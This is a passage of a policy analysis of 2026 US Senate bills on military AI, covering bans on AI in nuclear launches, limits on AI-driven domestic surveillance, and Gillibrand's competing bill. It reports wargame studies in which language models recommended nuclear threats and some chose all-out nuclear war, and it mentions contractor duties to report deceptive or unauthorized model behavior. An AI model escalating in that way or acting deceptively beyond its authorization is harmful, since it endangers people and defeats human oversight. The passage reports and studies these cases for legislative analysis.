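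The clause rules out a machine but does not name the person who must decide to launch, whereas the press release reserved that decision for the Commander in Chief. A president could still give general authorization to launch in advance, as Dwight Eisenhower did for some emergencies in the 1950s. Senator Slotkin's statement in the same release that the bill ensures "a human is on the switch" is closer to the text. Leaving the president out also avoided a separate fight. Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu, both Democrats, have long sponsored a bill to stop presidents from launching first without a declaration of war, and they might not have welcomed a law confirming the president's sole authority.

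The press release also refers to the decision to launch, while the bill refers to the execution of a launch. In military usage, executing an order means carrying it out after someone has decided to give it. Congress used the word this way in the defense policy act for 2025, which mentions human actions "in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear weapons. On that reading, the clause bars the use of AI to carry out a launch but doesn't cover how the president decides to order one.

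### A launch, step by step

If American satellites detected missiles rising from Russia, the president might have ten minutes or less to decide whether to launch in response. A land-based missile would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine near the U.S. coast perhaps half that, but warning and assessment would use up some of the time. The table shows the steps of such a launch. The last column assumes that any software involved meets the bill's definition of AI.

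| Step | What happens | Does the clause bar AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Satellites detect the heat of the rockets, and radars then track the missiles. | No |
| Assessment | Officers judge whether the attack is real and how large it is. | No |
| Advice | Commanders brief the president on the options and their likely results. | No |
| Order | The president chooses an option, proves his or her identity with a code and gives the order. | Doubtful |
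| Authentication | A command center sends a coded message, and the crews compare it with codes from a safe. | Probably |
| Crew action | Officers turn their keys together to launch the missile. | Yes |
| Flight | The missile steers itself to the target. | Doubtful |
| Fuzing | The warhead's fuze sets off the explosion at the planned height. | Yes |

If the president ordered a first strike, the sequence would start with the advice or the order.

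Replacing the officers who turn the keys with an AI program would clearly be illegal, even if the president had personally given the order. An AI fuze that used its own sensor readings to choose when to detonate would also be illegal. Banning such a fuze is a little odd, because people would already have made every morally important decision by then. Existing fuzes mostly follow fixed rules and probably don't count as AI, but the Pentagon's lawyers would want to check before anyone modernized one.

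The launch order is the most important step that the clause does not clearly cover. If software decided to launch and sent the order itself, the clause would probably forbid it, because sending the order would be the first step in carrying out the launch. But if software made the choice and a president approved it without thinking, a human would have given the order and other humans would have carried it out, so the clause does not seem to cover that case. The Senate's later defense bill instead refers to the "decision to initiate" a launch or detonation, according to the Arms Control Association.

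Authentication is an easier case. Comparing two codes doesn't require AI, but judging whether a voice on the telephone is the president's might. Crews can't act without a valid order, so checking the order looks like part of executing the launch. A lawyer could respond that such software serves to prevent launches, because it is meant to stop an impostor. A nuclear cruise missile might also use image recognition to navigate, but the clause mentions only launch and detonation, and the missile's flight falls between them.

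AI could also help choose targets in the war plans that supply the president's options. Senator Gillibrand's bill would ban that use, but Slotkin's would not.

### Commitments before the bill

The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration's main statement of nuclear policy, committed the United States to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing or carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. This commitment was broader than Slotkin's clause because it included warning, assessment and advice, but weaker because it was policy rather than law.

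In April 2023, Markey, Lieu and Representatives Don Beyer (D-Virginia) and Ken Buck (R-Colorado) introduced a bill to make human control of nuclear launches a legal requirement. Truthdig's *Senate Bill Aims to Prevent AI from Launching Nuclear Weapons* reported that the bill cited the 2022 review as existing policy. The sponsors wanted to protect nuclear command from "any future change in policy", a phrase quoted in IFLScience.

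The U.S. Senate's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* (2023) would have denied federal money for launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system that was "not subject to meaningful human control". The ban also covered autonomous systems that select nuclear targets, according to the summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals (*Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2023). Fox News reported that Markey also offered the idea as an amendment to that year's NDAA. Neither version became law.

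The 2023 bill was looser than Slotkin's in one way, because it would have allowed an autonomous system under meaningful human control. But it may have covered some systems that hers would not. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system for passing on launch orders if nuclear explosions had cut off its leaders. By most accounts, a few officers in a bunker still had to act. An American version without the officers could run on seismic sensors and a few fixed rules. It would be an autonomous system in the ordinary sense, but lawyers could dispute whether it was AI.

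Congress finally adopted a text in December 2024, as section 1638 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2025. The copy in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* has two parts. One is a sense of Congress, which sees opportunities for AI in early-warning networks, strategic communications and planning, and urges particular care. The other is a statement of policy that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It lists three places where AI might do so:

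- the way weapons systems function;
- the validation of communications from command authorities;
- the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires "positive human actions".

Press reports and supporters made section 1638 sound stricter than it is. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) described it as requiring positive human action. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, wrote in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that it kept final authorization "firmly under human control". But a statement of policy that uses "should" normally creates no enforceable duty. The main legal addition in Slotkin's bill is the phrase "is prohibited", although section 1638 is clearer about authentication and gives a better idea of what Congress wanted to protect.

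### What American and Chinese leaders agreed

In September 2024, at a summit on military AI in Seoul, 60 of about 100 countries endorsed a non-binding pledge to keep human control over all actions concerning nuclear use. China did not endorse it, GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment* reported. Two months later, Xi Jinping agreed with Joe Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included the point in its written account of their meeting. *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), an article from the Center for a New American Security, says the agreement took "a year of grinding diplomacy".

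Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that neither side had feared an imminent handover of nuclear weapons to AI. He called human control a "straightforward proposition" and a good place to start, according to The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). There was little follow-up. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reported that the United States and China both declined to join a declaration at the next military AI summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026.

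Talks resumed in the fall. In September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with "SI", the administration's term for advanced AI.

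The details of the agreement vary even within Bessent's interview, which Reuters reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In one place it covers "any military decisions", but in another it requires only that "no major military operation" begin without a human being involved. Launching a nuclear weapon would count as major, but the report does not quote Bessent on nuclear weapons. Requiring a human to be involved is also weaker than requiring a human to make the decision.

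Voice of America reported in November that no written statement released after the talks mentioned the agreement. China's own account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). That phrase covers far more than weapons and gives no specifics. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The 2024 understanding was narrower, but it was clearer what the two leaders had agreed to.

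### Does anyone want to automate a launch?

The obvious objection to the clause is that it forbids something nobody plans to do. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds et al., 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have promised in some form to keep humans in control of nuclear use. If the Pentagon intends to keep the US promise, the clause changes nothing today.

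But the idea has had serious advocates. In a 2019 article in War on the Rocks, a national security site, the American nuclear specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the country might need an AI system able to order retaliation by itself, because new missiles were leaving presidents too little time to respond. The strategic logic is that an automatic response removes an enemy's hope of winning by killing the president first. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experimental work by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, which found that automated systems may make nuclear threats more credible because they reduce human control.

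The clause would give up some deterrence, though probably not much, because the United States keeps submarines hidden at sea so that it can retaliate even after losing its cities and land-based missiles. An automatic system would add some credibility to that threat, but a software fault could start a war.

A statute would also bind later presidents. A president who wanted automatic retaliation would have to get the ban repealed or defy it as commander in chief. If the president defied it, the officers and engineers building the system would know it was illegal, and some would tell Congress.

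The ban's value as a signal to China or Russia is less certain. A law is more convincing than a leader's remark because it is harder to reverse. But a rival could not inspect the software to confirm compliance, and the bill would not oblige any other country to adopt the same ban. Skeptics worry that agreements with China will constrain the United States more than China, and CNAS accepts that Beijing's record on a 2015 cybersecurity deal is a reason for caution. This objection is weaker here than for other weapons, because the United States has already made this promise as a matter of policy and would lose little by keeping it even if no other country followed. CNAS also proposes talks between experts on what human control means in practice. The experts would have to settle questions that Slotkin's clause leaves unclear, such as whether approving a machine's choice counts as a decision.

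On balance the clause seems worth having, mainly because it is cheap. The more likely dangers come earlier in the sequence.

### AI in warning and advice

On November 9, 1979, computers at the North American air defense command falsely showed a massive Soviet missile attack because a training scenario had got into the live warning system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, saw no missiles and called off the alert. An AI system that combined the sensor data into one assessment could make that check harder, particularly if the officers saw only its conclusion.

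Because real attacks are so rare, most alarms from even a very accurate warning system will be false. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a real attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, and that a system never misses an attack but gives a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000. Over 100,000 days, it would produce about 100 false alarms and one real one, so an alarm would have only about a 1% chance of being genuine, even though the system is right 99.9% of the time. A president with ten minutes to decide might well hear the 99.9% figure and not the 1%. But better software could reduce false alarms, or confirm a real attack sooner and leave more time to think, which is why section 1638 encourages AI in early warning.

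Recent studies have tested language models as advisers or leaders in a nuclear crisis. Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios with no correct answer, 76 of them about how far to escalate. In the escalation scenarios, a model had to recommend one of five options to a nuclear-armed state: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The researchers varied the country and the wording, and put each question to eight models five times with the options in random order. They collected 380,560 answers across all the scenarios.

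The models almost never recommended using nuclear weapons. Google's Gemini did so most often, in 1.9% of escalation answers, and Anthropic's Claude never did. The models recommended nuclear threats much more often. Threats and use together made up from 8% of answers for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. The average was about 10% when the model advised the United States and 31% when it advised North Korea. Some of that gap may reflect the countries' real policies.

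The models' inconsistency is probably more worrying for a military staff. All five runs gave the same answer on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24%, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once would not know that asking again might have produced the opposite advice. Asking several times would expose the inconsistency, but a consistent model is not necessarily a restrained one. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

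Payne, a scholar at King's College London, had AI models play the leaders of two opposing nuclear powers in 21 games, with a total of 329 turns. In each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each model played a leader 14 times, counting both leaders when it played against itself, so one case is about 7% of a model's total.

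| Model | Reached the level of tactical nuclear use or higher | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Payne's scale ranks a threat of strategic strikes above the actual use of tactical weapons, so the first column could include a side that made threats but never fired. The easily quoted figure of 95% is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as putting forces on alert. GPT-5.2 did not choose all-out war in either of its two cases. To imitate accidents, the game sometimes replaced a player's action with a more extreme one. It did this after GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning in one game and a large nuclear campaign in the other. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war in one game.

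The effect of deadlines is more relevant to a real launch. GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. The scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of those differences. No model chose any of the eight concessions on offer, even when it was losing.

The two studies seem to disagree about whether language models share the human taboo on nuclear use. Payne found that the taboo was no obstacle, while Jensen and colleagues found answers consistent with it. The studies' designs may explain much of the difference. Payne's models were trying to win a long contest against an opponent who kept escalating, whereas Jensen and colleagues' models answered a single question. An adviser's job is closer to answering a single question, but a real crisis resembles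 Payne's contest because it goes on for days and has an opponent.

Neither study shows what a president would do with such advice. Both lacked human players for comparison and used models older than the best ones available in December 2026. Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier wargame between the United States and China, without nuclear options, in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts. Experienced officials might reject a reckless recommendation at once. A more ordinary risk is that they would accept a summary that left out doubts about the sensors, or a list of options that made a nuclear threat look routine.

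Slotkin's clause would permit all of these uses. Extending the ban to everything that informs the president would go too far, because it would also remove software that catches false alarms. The 2022 review's wording falls between the two, allowing AI to help but keeping a person in each step critical to informing the decision. For a missile warning, Congress could require an officer to check the original satellite and radar data before the warning reaches the president.

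## The limit on surveillance inside the United States

Subsection (b)(2) of the Senate text requires "an individualized, articulable legal basis" before the Pentagon may use AI for "monitoring, tracking, profiling, or targeting" people or groups in the United States, regardless of where the data came from. It also bars using AI "solely" to monitor, track, profile, or target activity protected by the Constitution or other law.

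The clause doesn't use the word "mass", so the limit would protect even a single person, and nobody would have to decide how many people must be watched before surveillance counts as "mass". But the limit would also apply to routine investigations and security checks that few people would call mass surveillance.

### The wording

The bill doesn't define its four verbs. In ordinary use they cover most of what an intelligence agency does with information about a person, but not how the agency gets it. The Pentagon could still buy, intercept and store data on people in the United States, and its analysts could still search that data without AI. Listing every phone that was within 200 meters of an address at noon takes only a simple database query. The clause would matter most for working out who owns the phones and what the owners have in common, which is much harder without AI.

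The word "articulable" comes from police law. In *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), the Supreme Court let officers stop and frisk a person based on "specific and articulable facts", which is less than the probable cause they need for a warrant. Slotkin's bill requires a legal basis instead of facts, so it doesn't clearly require any suspicion. A court order naming the person would qualify, and an open counterintelligence investigation of that person probably would too. The general authority of the National Security Agency (NSA) to gather foreign intelligence would not, because it isn't specific to any person.

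The bill doesn't require a judge's approval or a written record, and it doesn't name an official who must state the basis for surveillance. "Articulable" suggests only that someone could state the basis if asked. A language model could draft a separate justification for each of 100,000 people in an afternoon. If every justification relied on the same fact, such as having been in a certain square on a certain day, it would be hard to call the justifications individualized, but the bill leaves that question to the Pentagon's lawyers.

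The word "groups" is hard to reconcile with "individualized". Evidence that a militia plans to raid an armory could be a basis specific to that group. But if such evidence justified surveillance of every member, the Pentagon could use AI to surveil thousands of people in a lawful organization because a few of them had broken the law. The safer reading requires a basis for each person.

The sentence on protected activity begins "In no event", so even a valid legal basis would not excuse using AI only to watch people protest or worship. But "solely" permits any use that has a second purpose. An officer who wanted to follow an antiwar group could say the aim was to protect a recruiting office from vandals. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Pentagon set up a database called TALON for reports of possible threats to military sites, and staff also entered reports on peaceful antiwar protests.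 The department closed it in 2007. Because TALON's stated purpose was security, a rule against monitoring "solely" protected activity would probably not have stopped it.

The bill's word "solely" already appeared in very similar rules about monitoring protected activity in the Pentagon's intelligence manual and the FBI's guidelines. Without some such word, an agency might have to ignore a man who announces a bombing in a speech. A use with mixed purposes would still have to satisfy the provision's main sentence, so that sentence gives protesters stronger protection.

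### The laws already in force

The First Amendment protects speech, assembly and association, but courts seldom use it to stop surveillance itself. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court voted five to four to dismiss a challenge to the Army's monitoring of civilian political activity. The plaintiffs said the program discouraged them from speaking, but the majority required them to show a more specific injury.

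The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and the government usually needs a warrant for a search. In the 1970s, the Supreme Court held that people lose this protection for some records they share with a bank or a telephone company. The Court limited that rule in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which required a warrant for seven days of location records from a phone carrier.

The Court went further on June 29, 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police had used a warrant to obtain data from Google on phones near a robbed credit union. The Court held that this was a search because people can reasonably expect privacy in records of their phone's location (Faegre Drinker, *Supreme Court Decides Chatrie v. United States*, 2026). The data covered only about two hours, but the Court refused to allow a "grace period" for short searches (the law firm Wiley, *Every Phone Leaves a Trail*).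 The justices voted 6 to 3 and left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was reasonable (Laperruque and Ringrose, *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, 2026).

Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 1978 to regulate spying inside the country. Under its original rules, the government must generally show a special court probable cause that a target in the United States is a foreign power or its agent before wiretapping them. In 2008, Congress added Section 702, which let agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies without an order for each target. The government had 349,823 such targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The agencies also get messages these targets send to people in the United States, and can search them without a warrant.

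Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that surveillance under it continues because the law keeps existing court authorizations in force until they run out. The current one lasts until March 17, 2027, according to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026). After that, the government would generally need an individual order for each target that FISA covers. Some senators want to revive Section 702 through the annual defense bill before the new Congress arrives. Baratta's *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (2026) reports that Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, expects a "very different 702" if the decision waits until 2027. Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, and other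 critics want to require a warrant for searches of Americans' data. Congress had not settled the question as of mid-November.

Much of the NSA's surveillance abroad comes under Executive Order 12333, which Ronald Reagan signed in 1981, and not under FISA. No court approves this surveillance, and a president can amend the order alone. The NSA still collects Americans' data this way, because their data often travels through other countries or sits on servers there. *Unopposed Motion for Leave to File Brief as Amici Curiae* (2026), a court filing supporting Anthropic from two civil liberties groups, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology, cites a 2013 press report that the NSA was collecting nearly 5 billion cell phone location records a day.

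DoD Manual 5240.01, from 2016, turns the executive order into rules for the Pentagon's intelligence agencies. The NSA has its own annotated copy, *Annex A to Policy 12-3* (2022). According to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, the manual's privacy rules, including its deadlines for deleting information, take effect as soon as an agency receives the information. But an agency may deliberately collect "publicly available" information about Americans if it reasonably believes a department function requires the information. Under the manual, this includes anything the public can buy.

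The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the armed forces to enforce civilian law unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. Courts have mostly applied the act to direct action such as arrests and searches. The act doesn't stop the military from gathering information for its own purposes, and a separate law lets the military share what it learns in normal operations with the police.

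### Purchased data

Amodei pointed out a gap in these laws during the dispute over Anthropic's contract limits. The police needed a warrant to get location data from Google, but a government agency can buy similar data from a broker, a company that gathers it from phone apps and resells it. Criminal Legal News' *Surveillance for Sale* notes that *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* both concerned data the police had demanded, so neither decided whether a purchase needs a warrant. The Stored Communications Act of 1986, the main statute on electronic records, restricts companies that carry or store people's communications, but not brokers.

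The Pentagon has bought such data for years. The examples below come from the ACLU and CDT brief, from Nextgov's *DIA Skips Warrants for U.S. Phone Location Data* (2021), and from a CNN report that the television station KEYT published.

| Part of the Pentagon | What it bought |
|---|---|
| Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) | Phone location data from around the world, through another agency. Staff moved the American records into a separate database, which they had permission to search five times in the two and a half years to January 2021. |
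| NSA | Records of internet traffic that can reveal which sites a person visits, including traffic entirely within the United States. Its director said in December 2023 that it did not buy the content of messages or Americans' phone locations. |
| Special Operations Command | Locate X, a tool that lets a user draw a shape on a map, see the phones inside it and follow one of them elsewhere. |
| "U.S. military customers" | Location data from X-Mode, a company whose code was in a weather app and in popular Muslim prayer and dating apps. |

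The DIA made only five searches in two and a half years and required approval from its lawyers, oversight office and leaders, but it could relax these internal rules. On March 18, 2026, the day after Slotkin introduced her bill, Wyden asked the DIA's director, Lieutenant General James Adams, whether the agency still bought Americans' location data. Adams said its purchases followed the law but did not answer yes or no, according to Biometric Update's *FBI, DIA pressed on purchases of Americans’ phone location data*.

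Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Intelligence Committee, defended such purchases at the same hearing. He argued that if anyone can buy the data, the FBI should be able to buy it to find a child molester or a cartel leader. The NSA told Reuters that its own purchases had significant value for national security and cybersecurity (*US National Security Agency buys web browsing data without warrant, letter shows*, 2024). An article in Lawfare called the NSA's practice defensible.

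Cotton's argument works better for a single record than for the profiles that Amodei warned AI could assemble from millions of them. A purchased location file usually has no names in it, but a phone that is at one house every night and one office every day probably belongs to someone who lives and works there. Software can match the house to property records and the office to social media accounts, then add web browsing and trips to a clinic, a mosque or a union hall. A private company could build the same profiles, but unlike the government, it could not add intercepted messages or arrest anyone.

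Slotkin's bill would restrict how the Pentagon uses the data, whereas Wyden's Government Surveillance Reform Act and Senator Schiff's bill would restrict buying it. Her bill covers more sources, because "regardless of the origin" includes public posts, messages intercepted abroad and files from other agencies. But it is weaker in one respect, because the records would stay on the Pentagon's computers and a later Congress could lift the limit.

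### Is mass surveillance already illegal?

The Pentagon says it does not need the clause. Newswav's *One of the lawmakers in illegal orders video introduces bill* reports that Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, said the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal". He is right about some kinds of mass surveillance, such as listening to millions of domestic phone calls without court orders, which would violate both FISA and the Fourth Amendment.

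His argument is much weaker for purchased data. *End-Running Warrants*, an article in a Yale law journal, found that buying data without a warrant broke no existing statute and that courts had not yet ruled on whether it was constitutional. The DIA told Congress in 2021 that *Carpenter* did not require a warrant to buy or use commercial data for intelligence. *Chatrie* makes that position harder to defend, because the Court now protects even short periods of location data. Government lawyers can still argue, for example, that the seller consents or that intelligence work is a special case, and *Chatrie* did not settle how those arguments apply to purchases. Pentagon officials could therefore profile a million Americans from purchased records and believe they were obeying the law.

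Officials have also been wrong about what the law allows. For nearly a decade, the NSA collected records of almost every phone call in the country under a statute that covered records "relevant" to an investigation. The government's lawyers had secretly decided that all of these records were relevant. The public found out in 2013 from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, and in 2015 a federal appeals court held that the statute had never authorized the program.

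The summary from the Office of Senator Slotkin made Parnell's reply easier by saying that the provision "reinforces" existing protections. NBC News, in a passage quoted by Townhall (2026), also reported that it would codify an existing Pentagon guideline. But the bill would also require the Pentagon to have an individualized basis before it analyzes data it has bought, which no current law clearly requires. Without that requirement, the provision would be mostly symbolic.

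### Whom the limit covers

The limit would cover the Pentagon's NSA, DIA and armed services intelligence branches, but not agencies elsewhere in the government. It would not have affected the FBI's searches of Section 702 data for Americans, which fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which would also be outside the limit because it is part of Homeland Security, has bought two AI tracking systems. According to a letter from the Colorado Attorney General (2026), one follows phones across a map and the other builds profiles of the daily lives of the people it monitors.

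The Pentagon could get around the limit by giving its data to an agency that is allowed to use AI on it, because the bill doesn't prohibit such transfers. The limit probably wouldn't cover National Guard troops under a governor's command either, since they are serving as state forces. It would probably cover a contractor that ran the AI for the Pentagon, although the bill doesn't mention contractors.

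The clause protects people based on where they are, not their citizenship. It would cover a Chinese tourist in Chicago but not an American student in London. Most of the Pentagon's privacy rules instead protect "U.S. persons", mainly citizens and permanent residents, wherever they are. Slotkin's test is easier to apply to location data, which shows where a phone is but not its owner's citizenship. The exclusion of Americans abroad is unfortunate, though, because the part of FISA that expired in June also contained the requirement for a court order to target them. The Fourth Amendment still protects them, as does the executive order's requirement that the Attorney General approve such surveillance.

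### A protest, a suspected spy and a base gate

Suppose 10,000 people march against a war, and a military intelligence unit buys the location records of every phone on the route. A 2022 report for the Director of National Intelligence warned that such data could identify everyone at a protest. If the unit asked an AI system to name the marchers and list their other political activities, it would violate the clause's main sentence, because attending a lawful march is not a legal basis for investigating anyone. The unit could get around the sentence on protected activity by claiming to be looking for threats to a nearby base. Even if the system matched 95% of the phones to the right person, the list would also include 500 wrong names.

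The case is harder if one marcher has threatened to burn down a recruiting office. The unit has a basis for looking for that person, but the AI may have to examine all 10,000 phones to find the right one. The bill doesn't make clear whether a brief automated look at everyone else counts as monitoring them. A careful lawyer would probably have the unit start from the suspect's known phone number or address, and would not let the system keep anything about the others.

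For a named espionage suspect, the clause would change little. Suppose investigators suspect a Navy engineer in San Diego of selling submarine designs to China. To wiretap the engineer under FISA, the government would have to identify the target, give the facts behind its suspicion, and specify what it wanted to intercept and for how long. The resulting order would be an individualized legal basis under any reading of the clause, and the Navy could then use AI to transcribe and translate the calls. Before the government obtained an order, an open investigation of the engineer would probably be enough for the Navy to use AI on data it already holds, since the bill does not require a warrant.

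The engineer's contacts are harder to judge. If the phone has 300 numbers in it, AI could profile all 300 people in minutes. A call to the engineer on the night the designs disappeared would be a good reason to look at the caller, but sharing a dentist with the engineer would not.

Security checks at base gates fit the bill's text worst. Many bases could use cameras with AI to read license plates or compare drivers' faces with their identity cards. This would monitor individuals in the United States, and may also track them if the system keeps a log. Federal law lets commanders control who enters a base, but that power applies to all drivers alike, so it is hard to call it individualized. The Pentagon could answer that each driver who asks to enter agrees to a check, which supplies a separate basis for each one. That seems reasonable for people at the gate, but it doesn't cover drivers passing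 on the public road whose plates are read by the same camera.

### Effects on counterintelligence and base security

These cases suggest that the clause would hinder the search for unknown spies more than the pursuit of known ones. Counterintelligence officers often start without a suspect. They might want AI to search computer logs for an employee who downloads unusual files at night, before they have evidence against any particular employee. Consent could solve this problem for the Pentagon's own staff. People with security clearances sign forms that authorize checks of their records, and users of military networks agree to monitoring when they log in. People with no connection to the Pentagon have given no such consent, and the clause is meant to require a reason before AI is used on them.

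Whether the limit covers defending computer networks is less clear. The NSA says its purchased internet records help with cybersecurity, and AI is good at spotting a foreign hacker's traffic patterns. Software that looks for malicious code arguably monitors machines, not people, but that distinction is harder to maintain once the software traces an attack to a computer in somebody's home. Anthropic's limit was easier to work with here because it applied only to mass domestic surveillance, and Amodei said the company supported AI for lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence. According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate's later defense bill is less specific about domestic surveillance than the rival Democratic bills. That would leave the Pentagon more room.

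The gate problem is more serious because this limit has no waiver. No Secretary of Defense would switch off the cameras at hundreds of bases, so the department's lawyers would have to interpret "individualized" in a way that allows the cameras. If they decided that a general power to protect bases was enough, the same interpretation might let the Pentagon use AI to scan everyone who marches past a base. Congress could avoid this by adding a narrow exception for people who enter military property or use military networks after clear notice, and by setting a short deadline for deleting everyone else's records.

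## The competing Senate bills of June 2026

Democratic senators introduced four more bills on military AI between June 2 and June 8, 2026. The sponsors were Kirsten Gillibrand of New York, Mark Kelly of Arizona, Adam Schiff of California, and, on a joint bill, Chris Coons of Delaware and Jack Reed of Rhode Island. The bills were timed for the annual defense bill, the NDAA. Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* reported that the Armed Services Committee would mark it up the following week and that Gillibrand planned to offer parts of her bill as amendments. Schiff's bill is 37 pages long, while Slotkin's has one working section.

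### Gillibrand: a vote of Congress for each weapon

Gillibrand's bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656; U.S. Senate, 2026), has the strictest rule on weapons. Under it, the Pentagon could not "develop, procure, field, or employ" an autonomous weapon outside a short list of exceptions. Most of the exceptions are for weapons exempt from the directive's senior review, such as supervised defenses for bases and ships, but the list also includes intercepting surface-to-air missiles. The ban applies whether or not a weapon uses AI, so it would cover a simple radar-hunting drone that might fall outside Slotkin's limit.

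For any other autonomous weapon, the Secretary of Defense would have to petition the two Armed Services Committees, explaining why semi-autonomous weapons cannot do the job and stating where, when and against what the new weapon would operate. The Pentagon's general counsel must certify that the weapon's intended use complies with the law of war. The Secretary must also describe safeguards against "flash wars", in which automated systems escalate a conflict faster than people can stop it.

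The military could field the weapon only if Congress then passed a joint resolution of approval, which has the force of law and goes to the president for signature. A member would have to introduce the resolution within 30 days of the petition. If the committee did nothing for 20 days, the resolution would go to the floor. The Senate could not amend it and could debate it for no more than 10 hours, which rules out a filibuster. The bill sets no similar time limit for the House, so House leaders might still delay a vote. An approval would last three years.

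The bill's design is clear, but its drafting has problems. The wording it prescribes for the resolution approves only a weapon's "operational deployment", so it is unclear how Congress would permit the development that has to come first. The bill also requires the Secretary to certify every excepted weapon, including semi-autonomous weapons, before anyone may develop or use it. The Secretary must confirm in the certificate that realistic testing is complete. Read literally, this would halt work on an ordinary homing missile until it had passed tests that cannot take place until it is built.

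Gillibrand's bill would also create a category of "high-consequence" AI. The category must include autonomous weapons, analysis of people inside the United States, cyber operations with effects outside the Pentagon's own systems, and software that recommends targets or combines intelligence for lethal operations. An under secretary, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs or someone more senior would have to confirm in writing that each application met eight requirements. These include realistic testing, a legal review, a record of known failure modes, logs for investigators and a fallback if the system fails. The Pentagon would also have to identify an accountable person, or chain of people, with the training and practical ability to stop the system.

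This category would cover Maven, which Slotkin's bill does not cover. The Pentagon would have to notify Congress 15 days before the first deployment, or within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances. But the duty to notify applies to a "category" of applications, so once the Pentagon had told the committees about one tool that recommends targets, it might not have to tell them about the next.

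Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association called the bill "ambitious" in comments to Responsible Statecraft. Roberto González objected that an official like Emil Michael could approve AI for lethal targeting or nuclear command. He is right about targeting, but the bill is stricter on nuclear weapons than he suggests. It bans AI outright for executing a nuclear launch and selecting the targets, though an under secretary could still approve other uses in nuclear command, such as early warning.

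On surveillance, Gillibrand's bill would bar the Pentagon from using AI to match the identity of a U.S. person in the country across databases, map that person's routines or contacts, assign a threat score or build a dossier. It makes exceptions for cybersecurity, for people who give informed consent, and for a "specific, credible, and articulable threat" to the military. These would solve some of the practical problems with Slotkin's clause, since drivers at a base gate could consent to a check. But foreign visitors would get no protection, whereas Slotkin's bill covers everyone in the country. Gillibrand's bill also forbids AI analysis of purchased data if the "primary purpose" is to get around legal protections, but an agency that considers such purchases legal would deny having that purpose.

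The bill relies partly on AI companies to report problems after deployment. A contractor would have 72 hours to report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and seven days to report newly discovered "deceptive behavior" or unauthorized actions by the model. The Pentagon would then have seven days to tell the Armed Services Committees. None of the other Senate bills requires suppliers to make such reports.

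Becca Wasser, the defense lead at Bloomberg Economics, told Defense One that Gillibrand's bill mostly codifies long-standing norms. That fairly describes its rules on testing and accountability, but the bill would also ban autonomous weapons that current policy allows the Pentagon to develop.

### Kelly: a definition of human responsibility

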